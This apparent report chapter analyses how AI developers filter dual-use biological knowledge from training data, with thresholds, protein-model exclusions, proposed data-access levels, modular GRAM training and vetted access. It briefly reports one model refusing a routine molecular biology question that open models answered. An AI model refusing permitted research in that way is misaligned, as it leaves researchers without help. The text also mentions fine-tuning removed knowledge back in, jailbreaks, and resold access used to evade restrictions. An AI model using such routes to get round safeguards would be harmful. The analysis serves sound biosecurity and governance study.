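Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling documents. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics. They selected 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activations, so that it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only its last word.

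Running this tool on the full training collection would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token because a word like "virus" can have a medical or a computing meaning.

To compare token filtering with document filtering, they trained models with 521 million parameters at a range of thresholds, removing between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. They wanted the models to lose medical knowledge but keep knowledge of biology, a closely related field. For the same loss of ability on medical papers, token filtering reduced ability on biology papers less than document filtering did.

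Token removal also had a larger effect on the target than document filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no effect on more distant subjects. Rathi and Radford's document classifier had a higher F1 score than their token classifier, 0.94 compared with 0.89. The two scores measure different tasks, but they show again that F1 is a poor guide to a filter's usefulness.

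Removing smaller pieces of text helps when harmful and harmless material appear side by side, but not when a single sentence is both, such as one explaining how a virus enters human cells. Rathi and Radford accept that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information. They also point out that their classifier detects text about medicine, which isn't exactly the text that makes a model good at medicine. Some passages may improve a model's medical ability without mentioning the subject, and the filter would miss them.

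When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They found that a developer with a poor classifier can partly compensate by lowering the threshold and training a larger model. The lower threshold lets the filter catch nearly all of the target, and a large enough model can learn the subjects it should keep from whatever text remains. But the more aggressive filters also made the models worse at everything else.

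### The threshold as a value judgement

For most of their experiments, Rathi and Radford used the threshold with the highest F1 score. This sounds neutral, but it contains a judgement about which mistakes matter. F1 can also be written as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of target texts that the filter deletes, FP the number of harmless texts it deletes, and FN the number of target texts it keeps. Adding one to FP lowers the score exactly as much as adding one to FN. That is acceptable when medicine is only a stand-in. For instructions on producing smallpox, it would mean that losing one harmless web page is as bad as keeping the instructions.

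A developer can derive a threshold from its own view of the two mistakes. Let q be the probability that a text is harmful, B the loss from deleting it if it is benign, and H the loss from keeping it if it is harmful. Both B and H refer here to a single text, unlike in the expected-value test for a whole topic. Deleting the text has an expected loss of (1 − q)B, and keeping it has an expected loss of qH. Deletion is better if

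qH > (1 − q)B

Adding qB to both sides gives q(B + H) > B, so the developer should delete the text if

q > B / (B + H)

| Harm from keeping a harmful text, compared with the loss from deleting a benign one | Delete if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times as great | 9.1% |
| 100 times as great | 1.0% |
| 10,000 times as great | 0.01% |

Two developers with identical classifiers can therefore disagree about a text without either making a technical error. One may think that a missed protocol could contribute to a pandemic, and the other that it adds almost nothing to what attackers already have. A better classifier improves both developers' estimates of q, but it doesn't measure B or H.

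Published thresholds can't be read directly in this way, because a classifier's score is often far from the true probability of harm, and neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues chose their threshold by this rule. If they had, and if the scores were true probabilities, O'Brien and colleagues' threshold of 0.0105 would imply that keeping a harmful text is about 94 times as bad as deleting a benign one. Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.939 would imply that deleting a benign text is about 15 times as bad as keeping a harmful one, which would be a strange view to take of weapons.

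One reason is that harmful texts are usually much more common among a classifier's training examples than in the real collection. Suppose that half of the examples were harmful and that the scores were accurate for that mixture, but that only one real document in 10,000 is harmful. A score of 0.939 means odds of 0.939 to 0.061, or about 15.4 to 1, in the training mixture. The odds for a real document are then about

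15.4 × (1 / 9,999) ≈ 0.0015

which is a probability of roughly 0.15 percent. On these invented assumptions, deleting at 0.939 makes sense only if keeping a harmful text is about 650 times as bad as deleting a benign one. The same threshold now implies great caution. Before choosing a threshold, a developer should have experts label real documents at different scores, to learn what the scores mean in practice.

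Using a single threshold also means treating all texts as equally valuable and equally dangerous. A complete protocol would do more harm than a news report that mentions one, and the only clear explanation of a vaccine technique is worth more than the hundredth copy of an encyclopedia entry. In principle, each text should have its own B and H, but these values also depend on what happens to other texts, since deleting one copy of a protocol achieves little if the filter misses ten others. The rule is still a useful check, because a developer who can't say roughly how much worse one mistake is than the other has no basis for choosing a threshold.

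### When harmful texts are rare

Even a good classifier deletes mostly harmless text if harmful text is rare. Imagine a million texts, 100 of them harmful. A filter with 95 percent recall deletes 95 of the harmful texts and misses five. If it also wrongly deletes 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless texts, that is another 9,999 deletions. The share of deleted texts that are harmful is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0094

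or less than 1 percent. By the rule above, running this filter is better than deleting nothing only if 95H is greater than 9,999B, which means that keeping a harmful text must be more than about 105 times as bad as deleting a benign one. For instructions that could lead to mass deaths, many people would accept that. For spam or insults, few would.

A second classifier that checks only the texts marked for deletion could reduce the number of harmless texts deleted. If it confirmed 95 percent of the harmful texts and wrongly confirmed 10 percent of the others, the filter would delete about 90 harmful texts and 1,000 harmless ones. Harmful texts would then make up about 8 percent of the deletions, but the filter would miss ten harmful texts instead of five.

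The harmless texts that a filter deletes are the ones that most resemble the target, not a random sample. If the million texts included 9,999 harmless ones about infectious disease, the filter could delete all of them and still have a false-positive rate of only 1 percent. A developer who wants to know how badly a filter affects vaccine researchers therefore has to measure the false-positive rate within their field.

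Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. To keep nudity out of the model, the company left out training images that an automatic filter scored above 0.1 for explicit content. The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, which tend to resemble nudes more than landscapes do. Stability AI acknowledged that this had made it harder for users to generate good pictures of people. Two weeks after releasing version 2.0, it released version 2.1, which it had made by training version 2.0 further, mostly with the threshold raised to 0.98.

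## Setting the line by biological category

The filters discussed so far judge a text or a picture by its content. Some AI models for biology train mainly or only on protein or genome sequences, which contain no words. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string in a 20-letter alphabet. The string for botulinum toxin is the same whether someone wants to make Botox or a weapon, so a classifier can't tell from the string how it will be used. But databases record which organism each sequence came from, and developers have used those records to decide which sequences to leave out of training.

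These models learn much as text models do. ESM3, a protein model, trains by filling in hidden positions in proteins. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that Evo 2, a genome model, predicts the next nucleotide, one of the four chemical letters of DNA. A model that does either task well has learned which changes evolution tends to tolerate. Researchers can use it to estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein, or to design a new protein. If the protein belongs to a virus, the same estimate can help someone design a vaccine or a more dangerous strain.

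### What ESM3-open and Evo 2 left out

ESM3's developers released the weights of a 1.4-billion-parameter version, ESM3-open. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses from the training set for safety, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords out of the part of the model that describes what a protein does. The developers' announcement, Biohub's *ESM3*, argues that sharing models speeds up research and helps people understand and reduce risk, but it also commits the developers to precautionary guardrails.

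Evo 2 trained on about nine trillion nucleotides from all domains of life. NVIDIA, which helped develop it, lists one exclusion, the viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi). The developers excluded these viruses to reduce potential misuse, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*, and when someone prompted the model for human viruses, it produced only random DNA.

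*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) summarises measurements showing that ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when trained without viral proteins. Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how mutations affect the fitness (the ability to function and reproduce) of viruses that infect humans.

Evo 2's developers kept bacteriophages (phages), which are viruses that infect bacteria, in its training data, while ESM3-open's developers excluded viruses in general. Phages have medical uses. In August 2026, Scientific American reported on phages designed with models that had not been trained on viruses that infect humans, and explained that bacteria would have a harder time resisting a mixture of genetically distinct phages than a single one. A developer who excludes all viruses gives up some of this medical benefit for little obvious gain in safety.

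Both lines also exclude some useful viruses, such as the adeno-associated viruses that serve as vectors in gene therapy, and could miss some dangerous proteins. Botulinum toxin, for example, comes from a bacterium, so an exclusion limited to viruses doesn't cover it. EvolutionaryScale's second exclusion partly closes that gap.

### Nested exclusions in ESM-2

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, compared wider and narrower lines by training protein models from scratch with different groups of proteins missing. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used the design of ESM-2, the predecessor of ESM3, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their data came from UniRef50, a public collection in which one sequence represents each cluster of similar proteins.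 The table shows the groups they removed, each of which contains all the narrower ones below it.

| Proteins removed | Sequences removed | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

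The researchers also trained an unfiltered model of each size. At 3 billion parameters, they trained only the unfiltered model and the two with the widest exclusions. They defined two still narrower groups, viral pathogens of concern and influenza A, but used these only to sort the test results.

Even a line based on biological records involves judgement. The last two exclusions in the table cover a whole family if any member infects humans. Feline leukaemia virus, for example, is excluded because it belongs to the same family as HIV. The records have gaps. The researchers took their pathogens of concern from official control lists, but had to match nine entries by hand. They also added three hantaviruses that cause human disease but had no human host in the database they used.

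The first test measured each model's loss on proteins it had not trained on. The researchers hid one amino acid at a time and averaged the losses over each protein chain. Loss is a natural logarithm, so it is measured in nats. A model that gives the correct amino acid a probability of 37 percent, or 1/e, has a loss of one nat, and a model that guesses evenly among all 20 amino acids has a loss of about 3.

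On non-viral proteins, filtering changed the average loss by at most 0.008 nats in either direction. A 0.008-nat rise would lower the typical probability of the correct amino acid by less than 1 percent of its value. On viral proteins, the widest exclusion raised the loss of the 650-million-parameter model by 0.161 nats, which lowers the typical probability by about 15 percent.

At the same model size, the narrowest exclusion removed about a tenth of one percent of the data and raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats. The widest exclusion removed 42 times as many sequences for about 1.6 times the effect. The extra effect of wide filtering grew with model size, so developers of larger models may have more reason to choose it.

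The small change on non-viral proteins may also hide some damage. More than four-fifths of the sequences in the widest exclusion, about 1.93 million, are not viral but only resemble viral proteins. They make up about 3.9 percent of all the non-viral sequences. With this exclusion, the average non-viral loss stayed within 0.006 nats of the unfiltered model's. If the test sample contained the relatives in proportion and the whole change fell on them, their loss could have risen by

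0.006 / 0.039 ≈ 0.15 nats

which is about as much as the loss on viral proteins rose. Nothing in the average shows that this happened, but it can't rule it out either. Separate results for the relatives would settle the question.

### Predicting mutations and shapes

Predicting a hidden amino acid is of little practical use in itself, so the researchers also tested whether the models could predict the effects of mutations. They used ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory experiments that each measure many mutated versions of one protein. For a mutation that replaces amino acid a with b at position i, the model's score is

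score = ln p(xᵢ = b | the rest) − ln p(xᵢ = a | the rest)

where xᵢ is the hidden amino acid at position i and p is the probability the model gives it from the rest of the chain. A high score means that the model finds the new amino acid plausible in that position. The researchers compared the order of the scores with the order of the laboratory results by Spearman's rank correlation. With no ties, this is

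ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of mutated versions and d is the difference between a version's two ranks. A perfect match gives 1, and an order unrelated to the laboratory results gives about 0. If a model ranked four versions correctly except for swapping the last two, Σd² would be 2 and ρ would be 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

Removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation across 31 experiments on viral proteins by 0.124 at 3 billion parameters and by 0.068 at 650 million. The drop was not statistically significant in smaller models. Filtering mostly prevented viral ability from growing with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the viral correlation rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The non-viral correlation rose by almost the same amount in both cases, 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

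The third test measured how well the models predicted which pairs of distant amino acids touch when the chain folds, which helps reveal the protein's shape. When viral proteins were excluded from training, the largest model's precision fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose by 0.6 points on non-viral ones. On all three tests, the exclusion reduced average performance on non-viral proteins little or not at all. Most of the unlearning experiments on text had worse results, though the researchers trained each model only once, and proteins have clearer labels than paragraphs do.

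### Most of the loss fell on one family

The averages for viral proteins combine very different results for different viral families. Among families with at least 20 proteins in the test, Retroviridae, which includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5 percent of the total loss of language-modelling performance in the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins. Retroviridae made up about 18 percent of the viral test proteins and less than 3 percent of the viral sequences that the researchers removed.

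Mutation prediction was similarly uneven.

| Family | Example | Experiments | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retroviridae | HIV | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviridae | Dengue virus | 3 | −0.294 |
| Orthomyxoviridae | Influenza viruses | 9 | −0.018 |
| Siphoviridae | Phages | 5 | −0.010 |
| All viral experiments | | 31 | −0.124 |

Six experiments on retroviruses account for more than half of the total fall (6 × 0.342 = 2.05, out of 31 × 0.124 = 3.84). The result for Flaviviridae comes from only three experiments, and its confidence interval includes no change. Influenza viruses have caused several pandemics, but excluding them hardly affected the model's predictions about influenza.

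This is probably because filtering can't remove an ability that the model would not have gained even from unfiltered data. The unfiltered model predicted retroviral proteins much better than those of any other viral family, with a loss of 1.05 nats compared with 1.64 for the next best. Maiwald and colleagues found that the better the unfiltered model predicted a family's proteins, the more filtering tended to worsen those predictions. They also note that ESM-2 is weak on viral proteins compared with other protein models. A stronger model might lose more ability with influenza, so a developer can't assume that the same exclusion would have the same effect on another model.

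Models can also learn some abilities from proteins outside the excluded category. In the two largest models, filtering did less damage to predictions of whether a mutated viral protein stays stable than to predictions of viral fitness. Stability depends on physical properties that all proteins share, so a model can probably learn something about it from non-viral proteins. A developer who wants to remove a specific ability therefore has to test for it, because the list of excluded organisms is a poor guide to what the model can't do.

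When the researchers excluded only some virus families from the 650-million-parameter model, its performance on the other families changed little. Excluding a family therefore seems unlikely to do much harm to performance on other families, although it may also do little to reduce performance on the excluded one.

Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet converts a change in correlation into a change in biological risk, so these scores don't measure danger. They also found that modest further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance, and they suggest that society may need to control access to the models or the data.

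### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

A rule about access to data would affect every developer, whereas a filter changes only what one developer's model trains on. *Science* published a proposal for such a rule in February 2026. Bloomfield and colleagues, some of whom co-wrote the proposal, describe it in a companion paper. The proposal sorts newly created data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from them. The name imitates the safety levels of biological laboratories, but the two scales are otherwise unrelated.

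| Level | What a model could learn | Access rule |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Open to everyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use and limits on how much a user can download |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users must also prove their identity |
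| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Users also need approval for the particular use, and work in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants from families with pandemic potential worse than known natural strains | Screening before access, and the closest monitoring |

The secure environments for the top two levels would work like those that already hold patients' health records. Approved researchers run their code inside the environment instead of downloading the data, and only checked results can leave. Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop researchers from taking out the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data.

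Under this system, data about a single virus can fall into different levels. The plain genome of a human influenza virus would be BDL-1, because a model could learn only general patterns from it. Laboratory measurements of how well the virus evades antibodies would be BDL-3. Measurements of variants that evade antibodies better than any natural strain would be BDL-4. An exclusion based only on the organism would treat all three the same way.

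However, the levels depend on biological category as well as function, since every level above BDL-0 is defined partly by a group of viruses. Data about a bacterial toxin would therefore be BDL-0, no matter how deadly the toxin is. This narrows the proposal's scope but keeps some of the weaknesses of setting the line by category.

### The case for restricting a narrow band

Bloomfield and colleagues want the vast majority of biological data to stay open, because open data speeds discovery and lets scientists check one another's work. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on safety rules for early genetic engineering. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) also reports that the proposal's supporters want to protect only the small share of data that materially increases the risk of misuse.

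The *Science* proposal is based partly on how hard the data is to produce. Computing power and programming skill are increasingly easy to obtain, but measuring how thousands of viral variants behave still takes a laboratory and trained staff. If a dangerous model would need such measurements, controlling access to them could do a lot to reduce the risk while affecting few researchers. It could also make it safer to release biological models openly, since people who download them would find it harder to get the missing data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares this proposal with restricting the tools themselves, which would affect everyone who uses a restricted tool, including those who never study viruses.

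The Institute's results give this argument some support, because its models needed data from a virus family to predict that family's proteins well. Maiwald and colleagues call this encouraging for data controls. Two of them, Maiwald and Crook, also helped write the BDL paper, which doesn't affect the measurements but may have influenced the interpretation.

The same results also raise a problem for the levels. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that laboratory measurements matter most, because it is hard to predict how a virus will behave from its genome alone. But ESM-2 trains only on sequences, and adding viral sequences improved its predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins. Some of the ability that BDL-3 is meant to protect can therefore come from BDL-1 data, which has much lighter restrictions. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness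 from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if models could generalise well enough from them.

### Public data and unforeseen danger

The proposal applies only to new data because nobody can withdraw what is already public. Maiwald and colleagues say that most of the relevant data for protein models is in the public domain. Restricting a new viral sequence achieves little if thousands of similar ones are available to download. The argument for control is stronger for new kinds of measurement, and strongest for results that nobody could have deduced from earlier ones.

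The same fact is a reason to act early, since a scientist can release a restricted dataset later but can't take back a published one. But this argument, like the general case for precaution, could justify restricting almost any dataset.

Deciding which data will be dangerous is difficult. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US research rules for depending on whether scientists could have "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment would make a pathogen more infectious. They want objective rules that leave little room for local judgement, but their own definitions of the four restricted levels apply the same phrase to what an AI system might learn. They accept that the definitions are preliminary and that a workable version would have to specify virus families, types of data and quantities.

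The difficulty is made worse by timing, because under the proposal scientists would classify their data before they start collecting it. Some BDL-4 data comes from variants that experiments have shown to be more transmissible or more virulent, which a scientist can know only after the experiments. A project that starts at BDL-3 could therefore unexpectedly produce BDL-4 data. The rules would need to cover this case, for instance by requiring a second classification before publication.

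Category is much easier to apply than function, since a scientist nearly always knows which virus is in the sample. It is also the only practical basis for filtering a collection of plain sequences, because nobody has tested most of them for transmissibility or virulence. Function is a better basis when the data consists of measurements, because the scientists at least know which property they set out to measure. A combined rule therefore makes sense, but its two parts need different evidence. Someone should test which abilities a model loses when a category is left out of its training data, and how much a type of measurement adds to what a model can learn from public sequences.

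### Vaccine research needs the same data

The properties that define BDL-3 are the ones that vaccine and drug developers most need to understand. Vaccine designers want to know which mutations let a virus escape antibodies, because a good vaccine should still work against viruses with those mutations. Biohub reports that the companies BioNTech and InstaDeep trained an earlier ESM model further on coronavirus spike proteins, and that the resulting model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Other researchers used ESM models to improve antibodies against viruses.

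*Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution* describes how Ito and colleagues adapted ESM-2 to study the evolution of the virus that causes COVID-19. They used spike protein sequences, laboratory results on antibody evasion, and estimates of how fast each past variant had spread. If the data had been new and the proposal had been in force, the laboratory results and the spread estimates would probably have been restricted at BDL-3 or above.

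A rule restricting access to data has a clear advantage over excluding the data from training. A vaccine researcher can't get viral knowledge from a public model that never acquired it, but under an access rule could apply to use BDL-3 data and train a suitable model in a secure environment. The researcher would face delay, paperwork and dependence on someone else's approval. Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees controlling access to human genetic data in the United States can take months to consider a request. Secure environments also need enough computing power for AI training, which is expensive, and small laboratories would need public money to use them.

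Restricted data can also make models harder to assess. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily evaluate the capabilities of a model that may have trained on proprietary or state-controlled data. Independent researchers would need access to the restricted data, or to models trained on it, to find out whether the restrictions were worthwhile.

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, so that scientists could share data in real time. This would have covered most of the coronavirus work. But it would not help researchers prepare a vaccine before an outbreak, and data published during the outbreak would stay public after it ends.

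## Who should have access, and who should decide

Under the Biosecurity Data Levels, a vaccine researcher could apply for data that stays closed to most people. A developer could similarly offer the public a model that lacks some knowledge and give vetted specialists a fuller version. So before deciding what knowledge to remove, a developer should ask whether everyone has to get the same version.

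Until recently, developers more or less had to give everyone the same version of a model, because each filtered version needs its own pretraining run. Gradient routing, a way of controlling which part of a network learns from which text, could let them make extra versions with much less compute.

### How GRAM works

In ordinary training, a passage of text can change any parameter in the model. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method that multiplies these changes by a mask, a number that depends on the passage. In the simplest case, the update to parameter j after a text x is

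θ_j,new = θ_j − η · mask_j(x) · ∂L/∂θ_j

where η is the step size and ∂L/∂θ_j is the gradient for that parameter. The mask is 1 if the text may change the parameter and 0 if it may not. If the mask for virology texts is 0 everywhere except in one region of the network, the model can learn from those texts only in that region.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used this idea to build GRAM. Every layer of a standard language model contains a large block of neurons. GRAM adds a smaller block, called a module, for each category of knowledge that the developer may want to remove. Together the blocks in a layer produce

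h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ k_i · E_i(h_in)

where h_in is the list of activations entering the blocks, E_core is the original block, E_i is the module for category i, and k_i is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Training and use then go as follows:

1. The developer labels each text as general or as belonging to one category, such as virology.
2. On general text, the main network learns as usual. Some of the time, the training program also switches on one random module, so that the model learns to work equally well with and without it.
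3. On virology text, the main network and the virology module make the prediction together, but only the module learns from the error. The general weights are frozen.
4. After training, the developer deletes the module or leaves it in place.

With four categories, each on or off, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible versions. Filtering would need 16 runs to produce them.

In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues froze the general weights during the third step for only a random half of the category batches, because letting them learn from the other half made the model more competent in each category. This also allows some of the knowledge to be stored outside the module.

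### Tests from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.77 means the model predicts a given kind of text as well as an ordinary model did 77 percent of the way through training. An ideal version would score at least 1 on everything it should know and 0 on everything it shouldn't.

The first test used two million computer-generated children's stories on 48 topics. Four of the topics, including alien encounters, had modules. The table compares GRAM with filtering and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model as uncertain as possible about the forget set. The last column shows how much knowledge of the removed topics returned after brief further training on them.

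| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering on every measure, but a little training undid almost all of MaxEnt's effect. Even filtering left the removed topics at 0.78, presumably because a model trained on many other stories can predict most of the words in a story about aliens.

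The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens in each of four categories: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and programs in the language Lisp, which stood in for specialised private code. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering, which took five times as much computing for the five versions compared. Switching on all four modules worked as well as switching on one.

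GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training texts had no label. The score on removed categories, where lower is better, was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, which had to treat every unlabelled text as general. Roland and colleagues suggest that once a module has specialised in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts. This could matter a great deal in practice, because real classifiers miss some texts. But the unlabelled texts were presumably a fair sample of each category. If a classifier consistently missed one kind of text, such as forum posts, the module might have no similar labelled texts to specialise in.

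Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size, and the gap between retained and removed knowledge widened as the models grew. But these results cover only the version that kept virology and dropped the other three categories, so they don't show how well GRAM removes virology from a larger model. The researchers also trained the two largest sizes only once, and GRAM's score for retained virology at 5 billion parameters didn't fit the pattern of the other results.

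Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. The largest model tested is far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and nobody knows whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would weaken the separation. All the scores come from next-token prediction. Some dual-use knowledge may also be so entangled with general knowledge that neither GRAM nor filtering can separate it.

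The categories in these tests were broad, too. The virology module was trained on virology papers in general, so deleting it removes knowledge of vaccine research along with knowledge of dangerous experiments. GRAM makes it cheaper to give virologists a different model from the one everyone else uses, but it removes knowledge from the public version no more precisely than data filtering would.

### When two versions are better than one

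In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that safety systems that lack information about who is making a request, or why, refuse legitimate requests and allow harmful ones. He proposes giving dual-use answers only to verified users.

One of the invented cases from the expected-value test shows how much this could help. Keeping a mostly available laboratory procedure in the model cost 100 expected deaths a year, and removing it cost 200 lives, so a developer with one line for everyone should keep it. Now suppose that specialists account for 180 of those 200 lives and that vetting stops nine-tenths of the misuse. If vetting shuts out a share r of the specialists, the total loss is

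20 + 180r + 10

where 20 is the benefit that unvetted users lose and 10 is the remaining risk.

| Policy | Benefit lost | Risk left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the procedure | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Nobody has it | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Vetted users have it, all specialists admitted | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Vetted users have it, half of the specialists shut out | 110 | 10 | 120 |

Deciding access user by user is by far the best policy if the vetting is fair to specialists. If the vetting shuts out more than about 39 percent of them, the developer would do better to let everyone have the procedure.

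Most of the benefit also has to go to people a developer can identify. This is plausible for advanced virology but much less so for cybersecurity, because nearly every programmer needs to understand some security flaws. If vetted users accounted for only 60 of the 200 lives, restricting access would still mean 150 lives lost, even if vetting admitted every one of those users.

Some knowledge may not belong in any version of a model. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of biology requests, recommends that developers remove its most restricted category from pretraining data and refuse it to everyone except researchers who are testing the filter. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could access a second category, and everyone could access the rest.

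*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that removing dual-use abilities from every deployed model could make the models useless to legitimate researchers. It describes two alternatives. Vetted users could connect to a separate, secured model that has the ability, or everyone could use a single model that has it, with a permission check whenever somebody tries to use the ability. The second option is more convenient, but it leaves the knowledge in the model everyone uses, where a jailbreak might reach it.

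OpenAI already gives some users more access than others. Under its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, vetted organisations can use its main models for work such as vaccine development. It also offers a specialist model, GPT-Rosalind, free to selected developers and government partners working on pandemic preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, though the company still blocks help with weapons. Unlike GRAM, which would change the knowledge in the model, this programme changes what the model is allowed to tell a customer.

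### Who passes the vetting

To qualify for trusted access, an applicant must have a verifiable affiliation with an organisation, authority to apply on its behalf, and a research purpose that fits its mission. The application also includes questions about misconduct policies, controls on insiders and a named person who oversees access. A large university has all of these, but an independent researcher can't supply them and a small laboratory may struggle to.

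Researchers have complained about this in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. A virologist in Taiwan reports being unable to apply because they pay for a personal account, as their university has no institutional one. A biomedical researcher warns that the restrictions add a barrier for scientists in Brazil and elsewhere who already have less equipment and funding. These are unchecked anecdotes from people annoyed enough to post, but the affiliation rule they object to is in the terms.

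*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) finds that if nobody defines a "qualified researcher", better-resourced applicants gain an advantage because they can navigate complicated procedures.

Requiring an institutional affiliation gives the developer somebody to hold responsible. A university can investigate its staff, whereas a stranger who loses a personal account can open another. But affiliation is weak evidence of intent. Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme, was an established institution. US investigators concluded that a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, although he died before any trial. A rule that admits a military institute and rejects a virologist with a personal account doesn't clearly select for safer users.

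A doctoral student in the forum thread proposes checking individuals every year, using evidence such as transcripts, grant numbers and publications. This would cost more per user than approving a whole university, and forged documents would be a problem. Scientific societies could do some of the checking, especially in countries whose universities have no contract with the developer. By the calculation above, the expense may be worthwhile, because a restriction that shuts out too many specialists can do more harm than no restriction.

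### Stolen and released weights

Anyone who steals the complete GRAM model gets every module. A developer can reduce this risk by storing the modules separately and loading them only on secured machines, but this is less convenient than having a single model. Vetted users can also pass on what they learn or resell their access, as happened with some of the Claude accounts that scientists used to bypass Anthropic's regional restrictions.

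For an open-weight model, the developer can delete the modules before release. AE Studio (2026), the company that led the GRAM research, promotes this as a way to make models both open and safe. Its chief executive says the removal held even when simulated attackers tried to train the knowledge back in. Those attackers had about half a million tokens of text per category, while O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with about 300 million, 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery from any method against an attacker with substantially more data or computing power. Much of the missing text is still on the web, and Axios points out that third parties can find it there and use it to fine-tune a released model.

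If a developer releases a model openly with the modules left in, it can't withdraw them later. Every user gets the same file, so the developer is back to drawing a single line for everyone. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests letting only credentialed researchers download the riskiest models, or letting researchers work with them in a closed environment without access to the weights. Under the first option, somebody could still copy a downloaded model. The paper also raises the question of whether some future models will be too capable for any safe level of openness, which would leave most of the world without them.

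When a company refuses a researcher's request, the researcher can currently turn to open-weight models. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (September 2026) compared six models on a question about a technique for breaking open human cells in clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The other five models answered, and an expert rated two answers from open-weight models highest. One question is a very small test. But if other developers' open models will answer what one company refuses, that company's refusal mostly affects people who can't or won't switch. If all developers removed the same knowledge from their open models, researchers who fail the vetting would have no alternative.

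### Four candidates for drawing the line

No general framework governs which risky biological data developers may train on, according to Euronews (2026), and some developers exclude data voluntarily. So, by default, developers decide what to exclude. The table compares them with three other candidates for that role.

| Who decides | Knowledge | Accountability | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
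| Developers | Know their models and training data best | To owners and customers | They sell the models and compete with one another |
| Governments | Can use secret intelligence about threats | To voters, in democracies, but not to people abroad | They want military and industrial advantage |
| Scientific bodies | Know the field and what it needs | Mostly to members and funders | Their members depend on research continuing |
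| Affected public | Knows which risks and losses it would accept, but seldom the science | Lives with the results | Patients, businesses and possible victims want different things |

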